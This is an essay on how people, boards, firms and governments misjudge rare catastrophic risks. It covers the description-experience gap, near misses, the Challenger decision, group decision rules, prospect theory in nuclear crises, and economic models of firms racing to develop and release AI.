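Suppose 1,000 people each observe 100 trials of a one-in-1,000 event and take the frequency they see as the probability. About 905 of them will conclude that the event never happens. The other 95 will put its probability at 1% or more, at least ten times too high. The average estimate across all 1,000 people is correct, but no individual's estimate is. Bids for insurance against rare losses split in a similar way, but those bidders knew the odds, so the split must have had other causes.

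Even professionals may not have enough experience to encounter a rare harm. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) gives the example of a vaccine that causes a seizure in two of every 10,000 children. A doctor would have to give 3,466 injections to have an even chance of seeing at least one seizure, and about 23,000 to have a 99% chance. A parent who has read the statistic may therefore fear the seizure more than a doctor who has given the vaccine for years.

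Hertwig and Wulff also discuss Mount Vesuvius, which last erupted in 1944 and has nearly 800,000 people living in its danger zone. They apply Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes that every daily probability of safety was equally likely beforehand and puts the chance that n safe days will be followed by another at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 20 safe years, or about 7,300 days, a resident can be more than 99.9% sure that tomorrow will be safe. But under the same assumption, the chance that the next m days will all be safe is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), which gives only about an even chance of another 20 safe years. The calculation leaves out everything geologists know about the volcano, but it shows how someone who decides each day whether to stay could be right to feel safe about tomorrow even though staying for decades is a mistake.

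### Does more experience close the gap?

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The gap between choices based on described odds and choices based on experience averaged about 19 percentage points when one option was safe, but only 7 when both were risky. Precautions usually resemble the choices with a safe option, because people accept a sure loss to avoid an uncertain one. Participants who learned from experience drew a median of 20 outcomes before choosing, and in 36% of trials they had not seen every possible outcome.

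People draw more samples when the stakes are higher, but still far too few to be likely to see a very rare event. In one experiment that Wulff and colleagues review, multiplying the payments by ten raised the typical number of draws from 11 to 33. A one-in-1,000 event would be absent from 33 draws about 97% of the time.

Researchers disagree about how much of the description-experience gap remains once people have seen a representative sample. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in 2006 that sampling error explains the gap, but Barron and Ursino (2013) dispute this in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*. Wulff and colleagues still found a gap in five of six problems when the frequencies people saw closely matched the true probabilities. But Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues, in *The reversed description-experience gap*, found that the gap reversed once they controlled for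 sampling bias. The type of problem may explain part of the conflict, since Glöckner and colleagues' data include many choices between two risky options, where the usual gap is small. The dispute matters less for a disaster that nobody in the sample has seen, because sampling error alone is enough to hide the disaster.

Telling people the odds does not always solve the problem, because experience can still change their choices. Hertwig and Wulff cite an analysis of 14 well-known choice anomalies, most of which disappeared or reversed after a few rounds of feedback, even though participants had a full description throughout. A warning also has more influence before a series of safe experiences than after it. But the 30-year flood figures in Chaudhry and colleagues' experiments kept their effect despite repeated feedback.

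A bad experience can make people too cautious. A cat that has sat on a hot stove may avoid cold ones too, so it never finds out that most stoves are safe. But caution often fades if people have to keep taking the risk. Hertwig and Wulff describe a study in which young drivers drove more carefully for at least two months after a severe collision, then became more reckless again in the third month. They also describe a study of 1,300 settlements that had suffered major floods, where people moved back towards the river in the second generation. People can survive these dangers and meet them again, so they at least have a chance to become cautious.

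### Near misses

People could learn from near misses instead of disasters, since near misses are usually more common and do no lasting harm. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) restricts the term to good outcomes that depended on chance. A last-minute rescue by a skilled crew does not count, because it shows that the crew can cope with the danger.

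In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but gave a significantly different rating after a failure. In another experiment, everyone saw the same failure data, but some also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. Those who read it tended to choose the riskier option.

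These participants felt safer without necessarily believing that the probability of failure had fallen. Dillon and Tinsley suggest that the feeling comes from association, while the stated probability comes from following rules. If so, asking managers for a probability would not reveal how safe they feel, and that feeling may guide their decision. *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events* (Kirshner, 2021) connects the riskier choices to base-rate neglect, one of the errors that Enke and colleagues tested.

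People can reasonably lower their estimate of a risk somewhat after a near miss. Suppose engineers think a certain fault in flight causes a disaster either half the time or one time in 20, and consider both equally likely. They should then put the chance of disaster when the fault occurs at 27.5%. If it occurs once without a disaster, Bayes' rule lowers that figure to about 21%. But the incident may also teach them that the fault is more common than they thought. If they raise its probability from 1% to 5% per flight, the overall risk of disaster per flight rises from about 0.3% to 1%, although someone who considered only the harmless outcome would conclude that the risk had fallen.

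*Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) extended the work to natural hazards. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011), both risk professionals and members of the public took fewer precautions after a near miss when they considered flood insurance or evacuation. Tinsley and colleagues found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen became complacent, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more care. The scenarios included a household, a cruise and an oil rig in the path of a storm.

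Evidence from outside these scenarios is more mixed. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter's study of South Carolina residents, whom Hurricane Bertha had spared in 1996. The study found no sign that this false alarm made people ignore the new warning when Hurricane Fran approached later that year. In *Near-losses in insurance markets*, Heinrich, Seifert and Then (2019) found that near-losses changed supply and demand when buyers and sellers had to anticipate one another, but did not change how individuals valued insurance. A near miss can therefore make a particular person less cautious, more cautious or neither, and a modeller would need to know how that person understood it.

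### *Challenger* and the normalisation of deviance

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Engineers had found heat damage to an O-ring as early as 1981, after the second shuttle flight. They found more damage on later flights, but all 24 flights before the disaster landed safely.

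The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised against flying in the expected cold. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it after a private discussion.

The presidential commission that investigated the disaster concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at NASA's urging, against the views of their own engineers, to accommodate a major customer. The sociologist Diane Vaughan disagreed in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that over several years, managers and engineers had examined each case of damage, judged it an acceptable risk and used that judgment as the starting point for the next, a process she called the normalisation of deviance. In her account, managers had not knowingly broken rules or gambled with lives to keep to a schedule, and pressure to keep flying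 mattered mainly because it had shaped what everyone took for granted.

Vaughan's account explains particularly well why people kept approving flights in formal reviews despite visible damage. It also fits Dillon and Tinsley's finding that people judge near misses much as they judge successes. The commission's account seems to better explain the last evening, when engineers objected and their managers overruled them. Vaughan replies that the engineers could not support their objection with the kind of data that NASA's technical culture required. One case cannot show how much each influence contributed, but the two call for different remedies. Giving engineers a veto would counter pressure from managers, but would do little if the engineers themselves had come to regard the damage as normal.

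Much of the data missing from the discussion before the Challenger launch came from flights without O-ring damage. Participants compared temperatures only among flights with damaged O-rings, which showed no clear pattern. When the commission later included the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above.

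The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from roughly one in 100 among working engineers to one in 100,000 among managers. Twenty-four safe flights could hardly show who was right, because even if the risk were one in 100 per flight, 24 flights in a row would all be safe about 79% of the time.

An organisation can also fail to learn from near misses because it does not record them. *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, from BYU News, reports that Peter Madsen and colleagues found that NASA catalogued and used near misses better when its leaders emphasised safety and the importance of a project. NASA was reporting few near misses when it launched *Columbia*, the shuttle it lost in 2003. A decline in reported near misses may therefore mean that fewer are happening or that people have stopped reporting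 them.

### The option value of waiting

If a decision can be postponed, people may not have to rely on the record they already have. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed in 1974 that an ordinary comparison of expected benefits leaves out a disadvantage of irreversible actions, which is that whoever takes one can no longer use what they learn later.

Suppose a government can flood a valley for a reservoir that would bring benefits of 4 in the first period and 10 in the second. There is a 10% chance that the valley contains something irreplaceable, whose loss would be a harm of 80 in the second period. A survey will reveal by the end of the first period whether it does.

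| Plan | Nothing irreplaceable (90%) | Something irreplaceable (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood now | 14 | −66 | 6 |
| Wait, then flood without a survey | 10 | −70 | 2 |
| Wait, then use the survey | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Flood now, if the flooding could be fully reversed | 14 | 4 | 13 |

Flooding the valley now has a positive expected value, so a government choosing only between flooding now and never flooding would go ahead. Waiting for the survey is worth 3 more than flooding now. The benefit of waiting comes entirely from the survey's information, which raises the value of delay from 2 to 9. Arrow and Fisher called this gain of 7 quasi-option value. If the government could drain the valley and restore it before the loss occurred, flooding at once would be the best plan.

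Waiting is better than flooding now only if the survey has at least a 57% chance of giving an answer and the government puts the chance of an irreplaceable loss above about 5.7%. A long run of harmless projects could easily bring the government's estimate below that level, and it would then have no reason to conduct the survey that could correct the estimate.

In *Learning to Wait* (2009), Ryan Oprea, Daniel Friedman and Steven Anderson tested whether people wait long enough before making an irreversible investment. Participants watched the value of an investment move up and down at random and decided when to buy it at a fixed cost, knowing that the opportunity could vanish at any moment. The best policy was to wait until the value exceeded the cost by a certain margin. When that margin was small, participants invested close to the right point on average. When it was larger, they invested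 too early, but came closer to the right point as they repeated the task.

Economists who assume optimal waiting may therefore describe experienced investors well and beginners badly. The improvement also depended on being able to try again. Purchases were irreversible, but a participant who invested too early lost only some money and could apply the lesson in the next round. Someone who causes a disaster by acting too early cannot. The experiment also concerned missed gains, so it provides only indirect evidence about how long people would wait to avoid a ruinous loss.

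### Learning from one case or none

In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz described how organisations try to learn from events that have happened only once or not at all. An organisation can study a single event in detail and from several points of view. It can also examine events that nearly happened, as airlines do when they investigate near collisions, or imagine events that never did, as military planners do when they run war games.

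These methods produce more ideas about what could go wrong, but not more independent observations of how often it does, because even ten detailed interpretations of one accident draw on a single event. March and colleagues also point out that a near collision is ambiguous, since it is evidence both that the danger is real and that the pilots avoided it. Members of an organisation may agree on an interpretation simply because it suits them, even if it is wrong.

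Tinsley writes that near misses come before many, if not most, man-made disasters. Investigators usually find these near misses by working backwards from a disaster. To estimate how dangerous a new near miss is, they would also need to count the near misses that were not followed by a disaster, which attract much less attention. Otherwise they could mistake a common and fairly harmless event for a reliable warning.

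The opposite error arises when the data come only from survivors. Imagine 1,000 firms that each run a 1% risk of ruin every year. After ten years, about 904 are left, and a researcher who interviews them will collect about 9,040 firm-years with no ruins. The surgeons' rule of three would put the upper limit on the annual risk at about 0.03%, one-thirtieth of the true rate. The researcher could avoid the error by starting from a list of all 1,000 firms and finding out what happened to the other 96.

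For an unprecedented technology, there may be no list of possible outcomes and their probabilities. Hertwig and Wulff describe this as a state with neither description nor experience, and say that research on the gap between description and experience has nothing to offer in such cases. People have to reason by analogy. Doctors in Wuhan did this when they had to judge whether a new virus was more like a common cold or more like MERS, a far deadlier disease. The choice of analogy can determine whether a decision looks routine or potentially catastrophic. If the disaster would leave no survivors, nobody will ever check that choice against a complete record.

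## Do findings about individuals hold for leaders, boards and companies?

Most of the evidence on rare losses comes from people choosing alone, but governments and companies make many of the decisions that could end in catastrophe. In the second half of *Homo Atomicus*, Harrington and Downer argue that strategists cannot simply assume that a state has the biases psychologists have found in individuals.

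They call it a category mistake to treat a state as a person with a person's biases. Kahneman, for example, argued that people rely on mental shortcuts because careful thought takes physical effort, and a state has no brain that could tire. The term "category mistake" comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who imagined a visitor who has seen the colleges, libraries and offices of Oxford and then asks where the university is, as if it were one more building.

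In contrast, Harrington and Downer think theorists can easily apply the assumption of rationality to a person, a firm or a state, because it is not an experimental finding. But a group can fail to be rational even when every member is. For example, when three ministers each rank three responses to a threat, a majority can prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

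| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister A | Strike | Blockade | Negotiate |
| Minister B | Blockade | Negotiate | Strike |
| Minister C | Negotiate | Strike | Blockade |

Three ministers might vote two to one for a strike over a blockade, for a blockade over negotiations, and for negotiations over a strike. The cabinet then has no consistent ranking, and whoever decides the order of the votes can bring about any of the three results. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in the eighteenth century. It affects any model that treats a government as one person, whether or not the model assumes that person is biased.

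### How a bias could reach a whole institution

Harrington and Downer do not consider their objection decisive, and they suggest two ways to connect individual minds with collective behaviour. One is shared emotion. They cite the political scientists Todd Hall and Andrew Ross, who describe how a feeling can spread between people, arise from concerns they already have in common, or result from social pressure to conform. Loss aversion has an emotional side, so it might become shared in these ways too. A state might then find it easier to forgo nuclear weapons than to give up ones it already has. However, a purely rational government could behave the same way, because it has already paid for the weapons it would be giving up.

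The more practical suggestion is to study how an organisation's structure and incentives affect the biases of people in key positions. An officer who decides whether to report a possible attack has real power, even in a large bureaucracy. Researchers could ask who receives the warning first, who can object, and what happens to someone who raises a false alarm. The answers could matter more than the average bias of the staff. An organisation may also act against its own experts' advice, as Morton Thiokol did before the *Challenger* launch.

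### Do officials respond differently from the public?

This approach still requires evidence that people in key positions have the same biases as ordinary volunteers. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected 26 studies in which researchers ran the same experiment on ordinary people and on elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. He compared how strongly each group reacted to 162 experimental treatments. *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022) reports that the two groups' reactions differed significantly for 39 treatments, and for only 19, or 12%, after correcting for the number of tests.

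When Guntermann and Lenz excluded 23 unsuitable treatments and combined similar ones, the corrected share rose to 23%. More seriously, they found that only 28 treatments had a significant effect on the public and only 30 on elites. If a treatment affects neither group, the lack of a difference is weak evidence that the groups are similar. Elites and the public differed in 43% of the cases where the public reacted significantly, and in 63% of the cases where elites did. These percentages may be too high, because selecting cases in which a small sample reacted strongly also selects chance fluctuations.

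The two groups seem more alike in their response to well-known psychological biases. Guntermann and Lenz found significant differences in 32 of their 90 combined comparisons before correcting for the number of tests. Without the established biases, they found differences in 27 of 66, so only five of the 24 comparisons involving established biases showed a difference.

Kertzer also compared the foreign-policy opinions of American leaders and the public in surveys from 1975 to 2018. After he adjusted for demographic differences, the correlation between the two groups' opinions ranged from 0.76 to 0.90, depending on the year. The apparent gap may therefore reflect leaders' backgrounds more than their expertise.

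These results give little reason to expect officials to be free of ordinary biases. But the officials usually answered researchers' questions without the staff, intelligence reports and time for discussion they might have in office, so the experiments provide only indirect evidence about the institutions around them.

### What managers pay attention to

Business executives seem to think about risk in a way that neither expected utility nor prospect theory describes well. March and Shapira (1987), in *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking*, concluded from a review of studies that managers respond little to estimates of probability. Managers' decisions depend heavily on which performance targets they are focusing on. They also distinguish sharply between gambling, where the odds are outside their control, and taking a business risk, where they expect skill and information to improve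 the odds.

Zur Shapira later surveyed 700 managers about their attitudes to risk and their past decisions. They tended to care more about the size of a possible loss than about its probability. In *Risk Taking*, Shapira writes that executives imagine scenarios instead of estimating probabilities, and that a wish to keep control and avoid especially dangerous results strongly influences them. *Decision Making without Likelihood Judgment* treats this as evidence that executives often decide without thinking in probabilities at all.

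If executives don't use probabilities when they judge a risk, a probability-weighting function has no input. An executive who takes a scenario of ruin seriously might reject a project whether the chance of ruin is 1% or one in a million. Another who finds the scenario far-fetched might accept the project in both cases. The insurance experiments showed a similar split between people who paid nothing and people who paid far too much. An executive who expects to control a danger may also dismiss an engineer's estimate of it on the grounds that it leaves out what management will do.

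Much of this evidence comes from managers' own accounts, which may not match their behaviour. A manager may describe a decision as a controlled risk because "gambling" sounds irresponsible.

### Groups and their decision rules

Boards and cabinets might correct their members' errors through discussion, but experiments have not shown that they reliably do. The psychologists Norbert Kerr, Robert MacCoun and Geoffrey Kramer reviewed the research in 1996 and found no general answer to whether groups or individuals are more biased. In a 2012 review, however, the economists Gary Charness and Matthias Sutter reported that groups usually come closer to the choices of a rational, self-interested player and make fewer reasoning errors.

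Discussion can also make a group more extreme. In experiments from the 1960s, groups often recommended riskier choices than their members had individually. Later studies found shifts towards caution as well. Discussion tends to strengthen whichever view most members already hold, so it may make a board very cautious if its members start out cautious, or reckless if they start out optimistic.

Kerr and his colleagues concluded that how a group reaches its decision largely determines whether it reduces or increases bias. Suppose three people must decide whether to take a catastrophic action, and each has the same independent chance of wrongly favouring it. The table shows how often the group would act under three decision rules.

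| Each person's chance of error | Any one can act | Majority decides | All three must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 40% | 78% | 35% | 6% |
| 60% | 94% | 65% | 22% |

A majority vote reduces the error rate when fewer than half of people would make the mistake, but increases it when more than half would. An experiment on individuals therefore cannot be used to work out a board's error rate unless the board's decision rule is also known. If all the other members always defer to the chair, the board's error rate is the same as the chair's under any rule. Requiring unanimity protects best against acting when the board should not, but it also lets any one member block action.

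Leaders can also bypass a rule meant to protect dissent. McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, recommends appointing a devil's advocate, someone who argues against the group's preferred plan, but warns that groups often win over or sideline such people. In 1980, US Secretary of State Cyrus Vance opposed a proposed mission to rescue the American hostages in Iran, and President Jimmy Carter held the decisive meetings when Vance could not attend. A model that counted Vance as one vote in the cabinet would have overestimated his influence.

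### Firms below target or close to ruin

Companies offer better data than cabinets, because researchers can compare many firms over many years. In 1963, Richard Cyert and James March proposed the behavioural theory of the firm, an influential account of how companies make decisions. In it, managers compare the firm's performance with a target, or aspiration level, which they take from the firm's own past results or from those of similar firms. If performance falls short, they look for ways to improve it and become more willing to take risks. Prospect theory makes a similar prediction if the target is the reference point.

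Managers may become more cautious when poor results threaten the firm's survival. The managers Laughhunn and colleagues questioned often switched to the safer investment when a loss could ruin the firm. One explanation, the threat-rigidity hypothesis, is that stress narrows people's thinking, so managers under threat consider fewer risky options. Managers may also want to avoid further losses.

But a firm close to ruin can have good reason to gamble. Suppose it must repay a $10 million loan at the end of the year or close. A risky project has a one-in-three chance of returning $12 million and otherwise returns nothing. If a safe project would return $11 million, the firm can survive without gambling. If the safe project would return only $8 million, the risky one is the firm's only chance of survival, even though it returns just $4 million on average. Being close to ruin can therefore make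 a firm more cautious or less, depending on whether the safe option would save it.

Audia and Greve (2006), in *Less Likely to Fail*, found only six earlier studies showing an effect of below-target performance on firms' risk-taking. Poor performance led to more risk-taking in four of them and less in the other two.

Audia and Greve explained the difference with a model that March and Shapira had published in 1992. In the model, managers shift their attention between the target and a survival point, the level of performance at which the firm would fail. When results are poor, managers who focus on the target see a gap they can close by taking risks, while those who focus on the survival point see a step towards failure and become cautious. Audia and Greve expected managers to focus on whichever point was closer. A large firm can absorb many bad years, so its survival point should usually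 be further away than a small firm's.

A study of 11 Japanese shipbuilders between 1974 and 1995, using 178 yearly observations, measured risk-taking by factory expansion, including growth in machinery, other property and the workforce. Expansion was risky because demand for ships fluctuated widely, shipyards had few other uses, and the firms guaranteed their workers lifetime employment. Among firms below their performance targets, small ones took fewer risks as performance worsened, while large ones either took more risks or did not change.

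The pattern fits the model, but firm size is only a rough measure of distance from ruin. Small firms with poor results may have stopped expanding because banks refused to lend to them, even if their managers wanted to expand. The small firms were also small only relative to the others in the study, since all 11 firms were listed on a stock exchange and one of the smaller ones had 589 employees. The study leaves out 12 unlisted shipbuilders, two of which failed during the period, because Audia and Greve could not obtain their accounts.

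Experiments can test the role of attention without these problems. *Aspirations or survival* reports four randomised studies of the model. In the first, participants who focused on the aspiration level were more likely to choose a risky option when below it than when above it. This supports part of the model, although the participants had no real firm to lose.

Two firms with identical results could thus respond in opposite ways to the same opportunity. A modeller would need to know each firm's target, how close it was to failure, and whether its managers were focused on the target or on the risk of failure. Even the target can be ambiguous. A firm that earned 8% last year and 6% this year is below its own past performance but ahead of competitors that earned 4%.

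### Prospect theory in nuclear crises

Political scientists have also applied prospect theory to leaders who faced a possible nuclear war. In *A Cognitive Theory of Deterrence*, Berejikian (2002) replaced the rational players in three standard deterrence games with players who follow prospect theory. The incentives were much the same, but the new model implied different conditions for successful deterrence and unfamiliar reasons for its failure.

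A made-up case shows how a threat could fail in such a model. If a leader does nothing, the country will end up 10 units worse off than before the crisis. If the leader attacks, there is an even chance of restoring the old position or of ending up 22 units worse off. Attacking loses 11 units on average, so a leader who cared only about the average would do nothing. A leader who follows the 1992 formulas, with the old position as the reference point, values doing nothing at about −17 and attacking at about −15.5, and therefore attacks.

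*Prospect theory and the cuban missile crisis* (Haas, 2001) compared the predictions of expected utility theory and prospect theory with the choices Kennedy and Khrushchev made in October 1962, after the Soviet Union had placed nuclear missiles in Cuba. Haas used newly released American and Soviet records to estimate the benefits, harms and chances of success that the leaders saw before each major decision. The evidence favoured prospect theory for both leaders' most important decisions. Both saw themselves as losing and took risks that expected utility theory would not justify.

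Haas applied the theory to choices whose outcomes the leaders considered moderately or highly likely. His results therefore support the claim that people gamble to avoid losses, but do not show how leaders weigh a one-in-a-million chance of disaster. They also come from two men in a single crisis.

Other theories can explain some of the same events. *Rationality at the Brink*, a 1978 article, argues that leaders in a crisis want to avoid both war and a humiliating retreat. When the situation is ambiguous, they may relieve this conflict by convincing themselves that one policy achieves both aims. The article finds this pattern in Kennedy's decisions. The record of one crisis may fit both a leader who knowingly gambles to avoid a loss and one who no longer recognises the gamble, though the two need different kinds of advice.

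### Choosing the reference point afterwards

The main objection to these applications is that the analyst usually chooses the reference point after the outcome is known. In the made-up case, suppose the leader has come to terms with being 10 units worse off. Doing nothing then counts as no change, with a value of 0. Attacking becomes an even chance of gaining 10 units or losing 12, which has a value of about −6 under the 1992 formulas. The model now predicts that the leader will do nothing, although the possible outcomes and their probabilities are the same as before.

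An analyst can explain an attack by saying that the leader still hoped to restore the old position, or explain inaction by saying that the leader had accepted the loss. A theory that can explain either choice in this way does not predict what the leader will do.

Haas partly answers this objection by using records to establish what the leaders thought before each decision. But he knew what they went on to do, which could influence anyone's reading of an ambiguous document. In a stricter test, historians would identify the reference point from papers written before the decision, without knowing what was decided. Researchers who study companies can guard against this bias more easily, because they can choose a formula for the target in advance and apply it to every firm.

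McDermott discusses four other biases that could affect decisions about nuclear weapons:

- Overconfidence means being more sure of one's judgments than their accuracy justifies.
- The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take, which can also lead people to expect too much success at too little cost.
- The illusion of validity makes people trust a prediction because it fits a coherent story.
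- The prominence effect occurs when the need to justify a decision leads people to give one value, such as national security, priority over almost everything else, including enormous harm to foreigners.

Some of the evidence comes from experiments with simulated war games, in which more overconfident players were more likely to attack. In a study by the psychologist Scott Plous, people judged a nuclear war following a Soviet-NATO conflict to be more likely than a nuclear war from any cause. That cannot be true, because a nuclear war from any cause includes one that follows such a conflict.

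McDermott expects such biases to have the most influence in regimes where one leader faces few institutional limits and chooses advisers for loyalty. Her examples include Vladimir Putin, who she says expected to win the war in Ukraine in three days. This case illustrates overconfidence, but it stands out because the plan failed, so it cannot show how often confident leaders are wrong.

McDermott suggests that leaders practise using checklists before a crisis, with questions about their most important values and other possible explanations for what they are seeing. She thinks the leaders who most need such a procedure are also the least likely to adopt it. She credits checklists in hospitals with saving more than 100,000 lives a year. Hospitals can count deaths among thousands of patients, but nobody could measure the effect of a launch checklist in the same way. Rehearsals could at least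 show whether leaders follow the checklist under time pressure.

### Petrov and Arkhipov

Sometimes the person whose judgment matters most is not the leader. Harrington and Downer give the examples of two Soviet officers, Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov. In September 1983, Petrov was on duty at an early-warning centre when its computers indicated that the United States had launched several missiles. He reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles.

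Arkhipov was on a submarine near Cuba during the 1962 crisis when American ships dropped small explosive charges to force it to the surface. In the usual account, which historians still debate, the captain wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo and Arkhipov refused to agree. His consent was needed only because he was a senior officer of the flotilla and happened to be on board. On the other submarines, two officers could have approved a launch. If each officer had a 40% chance of wrongly agreeing, independently of the others, requiring a third officer's consent would have reduced the chance of a launch from 16% to about 6%.

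Petrov could not launch anything himself, but his report influenced what his superiors believed. If he had reported the alarm as a real attack, they might still have waited for confirmation from radar, so nobody can know whether he prevented a war.

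## What do models of AI release assume about the firms that decide?

Most economic models of AI development treat a company as one rational player that cares only about its average payoff. They leave out the targets, fears and internal disputes that seem to affect how real firms respond to danger. In an AI race model, developers compete to be first and choose how much safety to give up for speed. Most of the models concern how fast or how far firms develop AI, and only some concern the decision to release it, but the incentives are much the same for both.

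### The first race model

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman imagined several teams racing to build a powerful AI. Each team chooses how careful to be, and care slows it down. The first team to finish wins, and the chance of disaster depends only on how careful that team was. According to *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which restates the model, every team gets a payoff of zero if a disaster happens.

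Suppose two equally capable teams both work at a safety level with a 90% chance of avoiding disaster. Each is equally likely to finish first, so each has a 45% chance of winning without a disaster. If one team cuts its safety to 85% and is then certain to finish first, that chance rises to 85%. The other team has the same incentive, so both keep cutting safety.

Some early models assume that each developer's disaster harms only that developer. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a developer runs the risk only when it ignores safety procedures, so one that follows them half the time runs it half the time, and a reckless rival does not expose a careful developer to disaster. Most of the newer models assume that one developer's disaster ruins them all.

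### When would a rational firm stop?

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, ask how far two competing firms would push a dangerous technology. Both firms advance at the same steady speed, and a firm that stops cannot start again. A firm's profits rise as its own technology improves and fall as its rival's does. While either firm is advancing, a disaster could end both firms' profits for ever. The danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so it disappears once both firms have stopped.

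To decide whether to take another step, a firm compares two percentages. One is how much the step would raise all its future profits if its rival stayed where it was. The other is the chance that the step causes the disaster. With π for the rate of profit, t for the level both firms have reached and λ for the rate of disaster, a firm that expects its rival to stand still continues while

∂ log π / ∂(own technology) > λ(t).

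If a step would add 3% to profits, the firm takes it when the chance of causing the disaster is 2%, but not when the chance is above 3%. The firm's size doesn't affect the decision, because the gain and the loss are both fractions of the same future profits.

This rule gives the furthest point that rational firms would reach if they could see each other stop. A firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and, with nobody left to race, will prefer to stop too. The nearest stopping point is where a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. With one set of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrative values, the nearest point is 1.9 units along and the furthest is 3.5. The rate of disaster is almost twice as high at the furthest point, so competition can make firms accept more danger than a firm with no serious rival would.

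Firms may go even further if they learn late that a rival has stopped. If the delay is long enough, neither firm gains by stopping alone, and both may race until disaster happens. But in one of the paper's examples, the average delay would have to be more than 15 times as long as racing takes, on average, to cause disaster, so slow news alone is unlikely to cause ruin in that case.

### Three zones of trust

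Doubts about the rival's rationality do more harm. Fudenberg and Koh add a little irrationality to the model by supposing that each firm might be a "crazy" type that never stops. A rational firm's choice then depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to be rational. The table applies the formulas to the values in the paper's example, with news of a stop taking two units of time on average to arrive.

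| Chance that the rival is rational | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Neither firm ever stops, and disaster is certain |
| About 9% to 17% | Two rational firms may both stop at once or race until the disaster |
| Above about 17% | Two rational firms become less and less likely to race for ever as trust grows |

If two rational firms each see a 50% chance that the other is crazy, the probability that they race forever is less than 5%. In this example, ruin is certain only when each firm is more than 90% sure that the other is crazy.

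Trust between rational firms does not protect anyone from a firm that really is crazy. If each of two firms has a 50% chance of being rational, there is a 75% chance that at least one never stops. If each is 99% likely to be rational, the chance is still about 2%. The formula for at least one deviation applies here too, but the deviation is a permanent trait of the firm rather than an occasional mistake.

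Faster news of a rival's actions can also make firms less willing to stop. When each firm gives the other about an 8% chance of being rational and news takes 2.5 units of time to arrive, both may agree to stop together. If the delay falls to 2 units, each would rather keep racing until it sees the other stop, so the agreement fails. Stopping becomes worthwhile again only when the delay falls to about half a unit. Better monitoring of AI companies could therefore encourage or discourage stopping, depending on how much they already trust one another.

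### Limited liability

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster reduces a firm's profits to zero, the worst outcome the firm can face. They mainly interpret a disaster as the end of the whole industry. Limited liability sets a similar limit in disasters that people survive, because shareholders can lose what they invested but do not normally have to pay the company's remaining debts.

Suppose a company is worth $100 billion. Another step would add $3 billion to its value but carry a 2% chance of destroying it, an expected loss of about $2 billion, so the company takes the step. If the disaster would also do $10 trillion of harm to everyone else, the expected harm to others is $200 billion, but the company's calculation stays the same. A court could order it to pay the full $10 trillion, but the people harmed would recover at most what the company still owned.

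Executives and employees would suffer in a global disaster like anyone else, and many may also care about strangers. A model that includes only profits leaves out both motives, so it could underestimate how cautious a company is, especially if the people in charge think the danger is real.

A firm with little to lose may also take more risks. Fudenberg and Koh consider a version in which the danger continues after development stops. The firm then keeps developing only if its profits grow by more than λ′/(r + λ), where λ is the current annual risk of disaster, λ′ is how fast that risk rises with development, and r is the firm's discount rate. Suppose r is 5% a year and another year of development adds one percentage point to the annual risk. A firm that already faces a 1% risk would need that year to raise its profits by about 17%. A firm that already faces a 20% risk would need only 4%, because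 it does not expect to enjoy its future profits for long.

### Why a larger disaster may not deter a race

In most of these models, firms become more cautious as the danger rises. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of a shared catastrophe can have no effect at all on when a developer deploys artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Two players are close to deploying it. The leader pays an investment I and, with probability π, its system is safe and worth V. Otherwise both players lose D. If the follower gets a share S of the value, the payoffs are

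leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The term (1 − π)D appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player subtracts one from the other. Leading is better than following whenever V is greater than I/((1 − 2S)π), whatever the size of D.

Suppose the system is worth 50, the investment is 10, the chance of safety is 90% and the winner takes everything. With a shared loss of 1,000, the leader expects −65 and the follower −100. With a shared loss of 1 million, they expect −99,965 and −100,000. Leading is better by 35 in both cases, even though both players would be better off if nobody deployed. Tan calls the range of system values in which players deploy despite expecting a loss the "suicide region". In this example, it runs from about 11 to 122 when the loss is 1,000, and from about 11 to 111,000 when the loss is 1 million.

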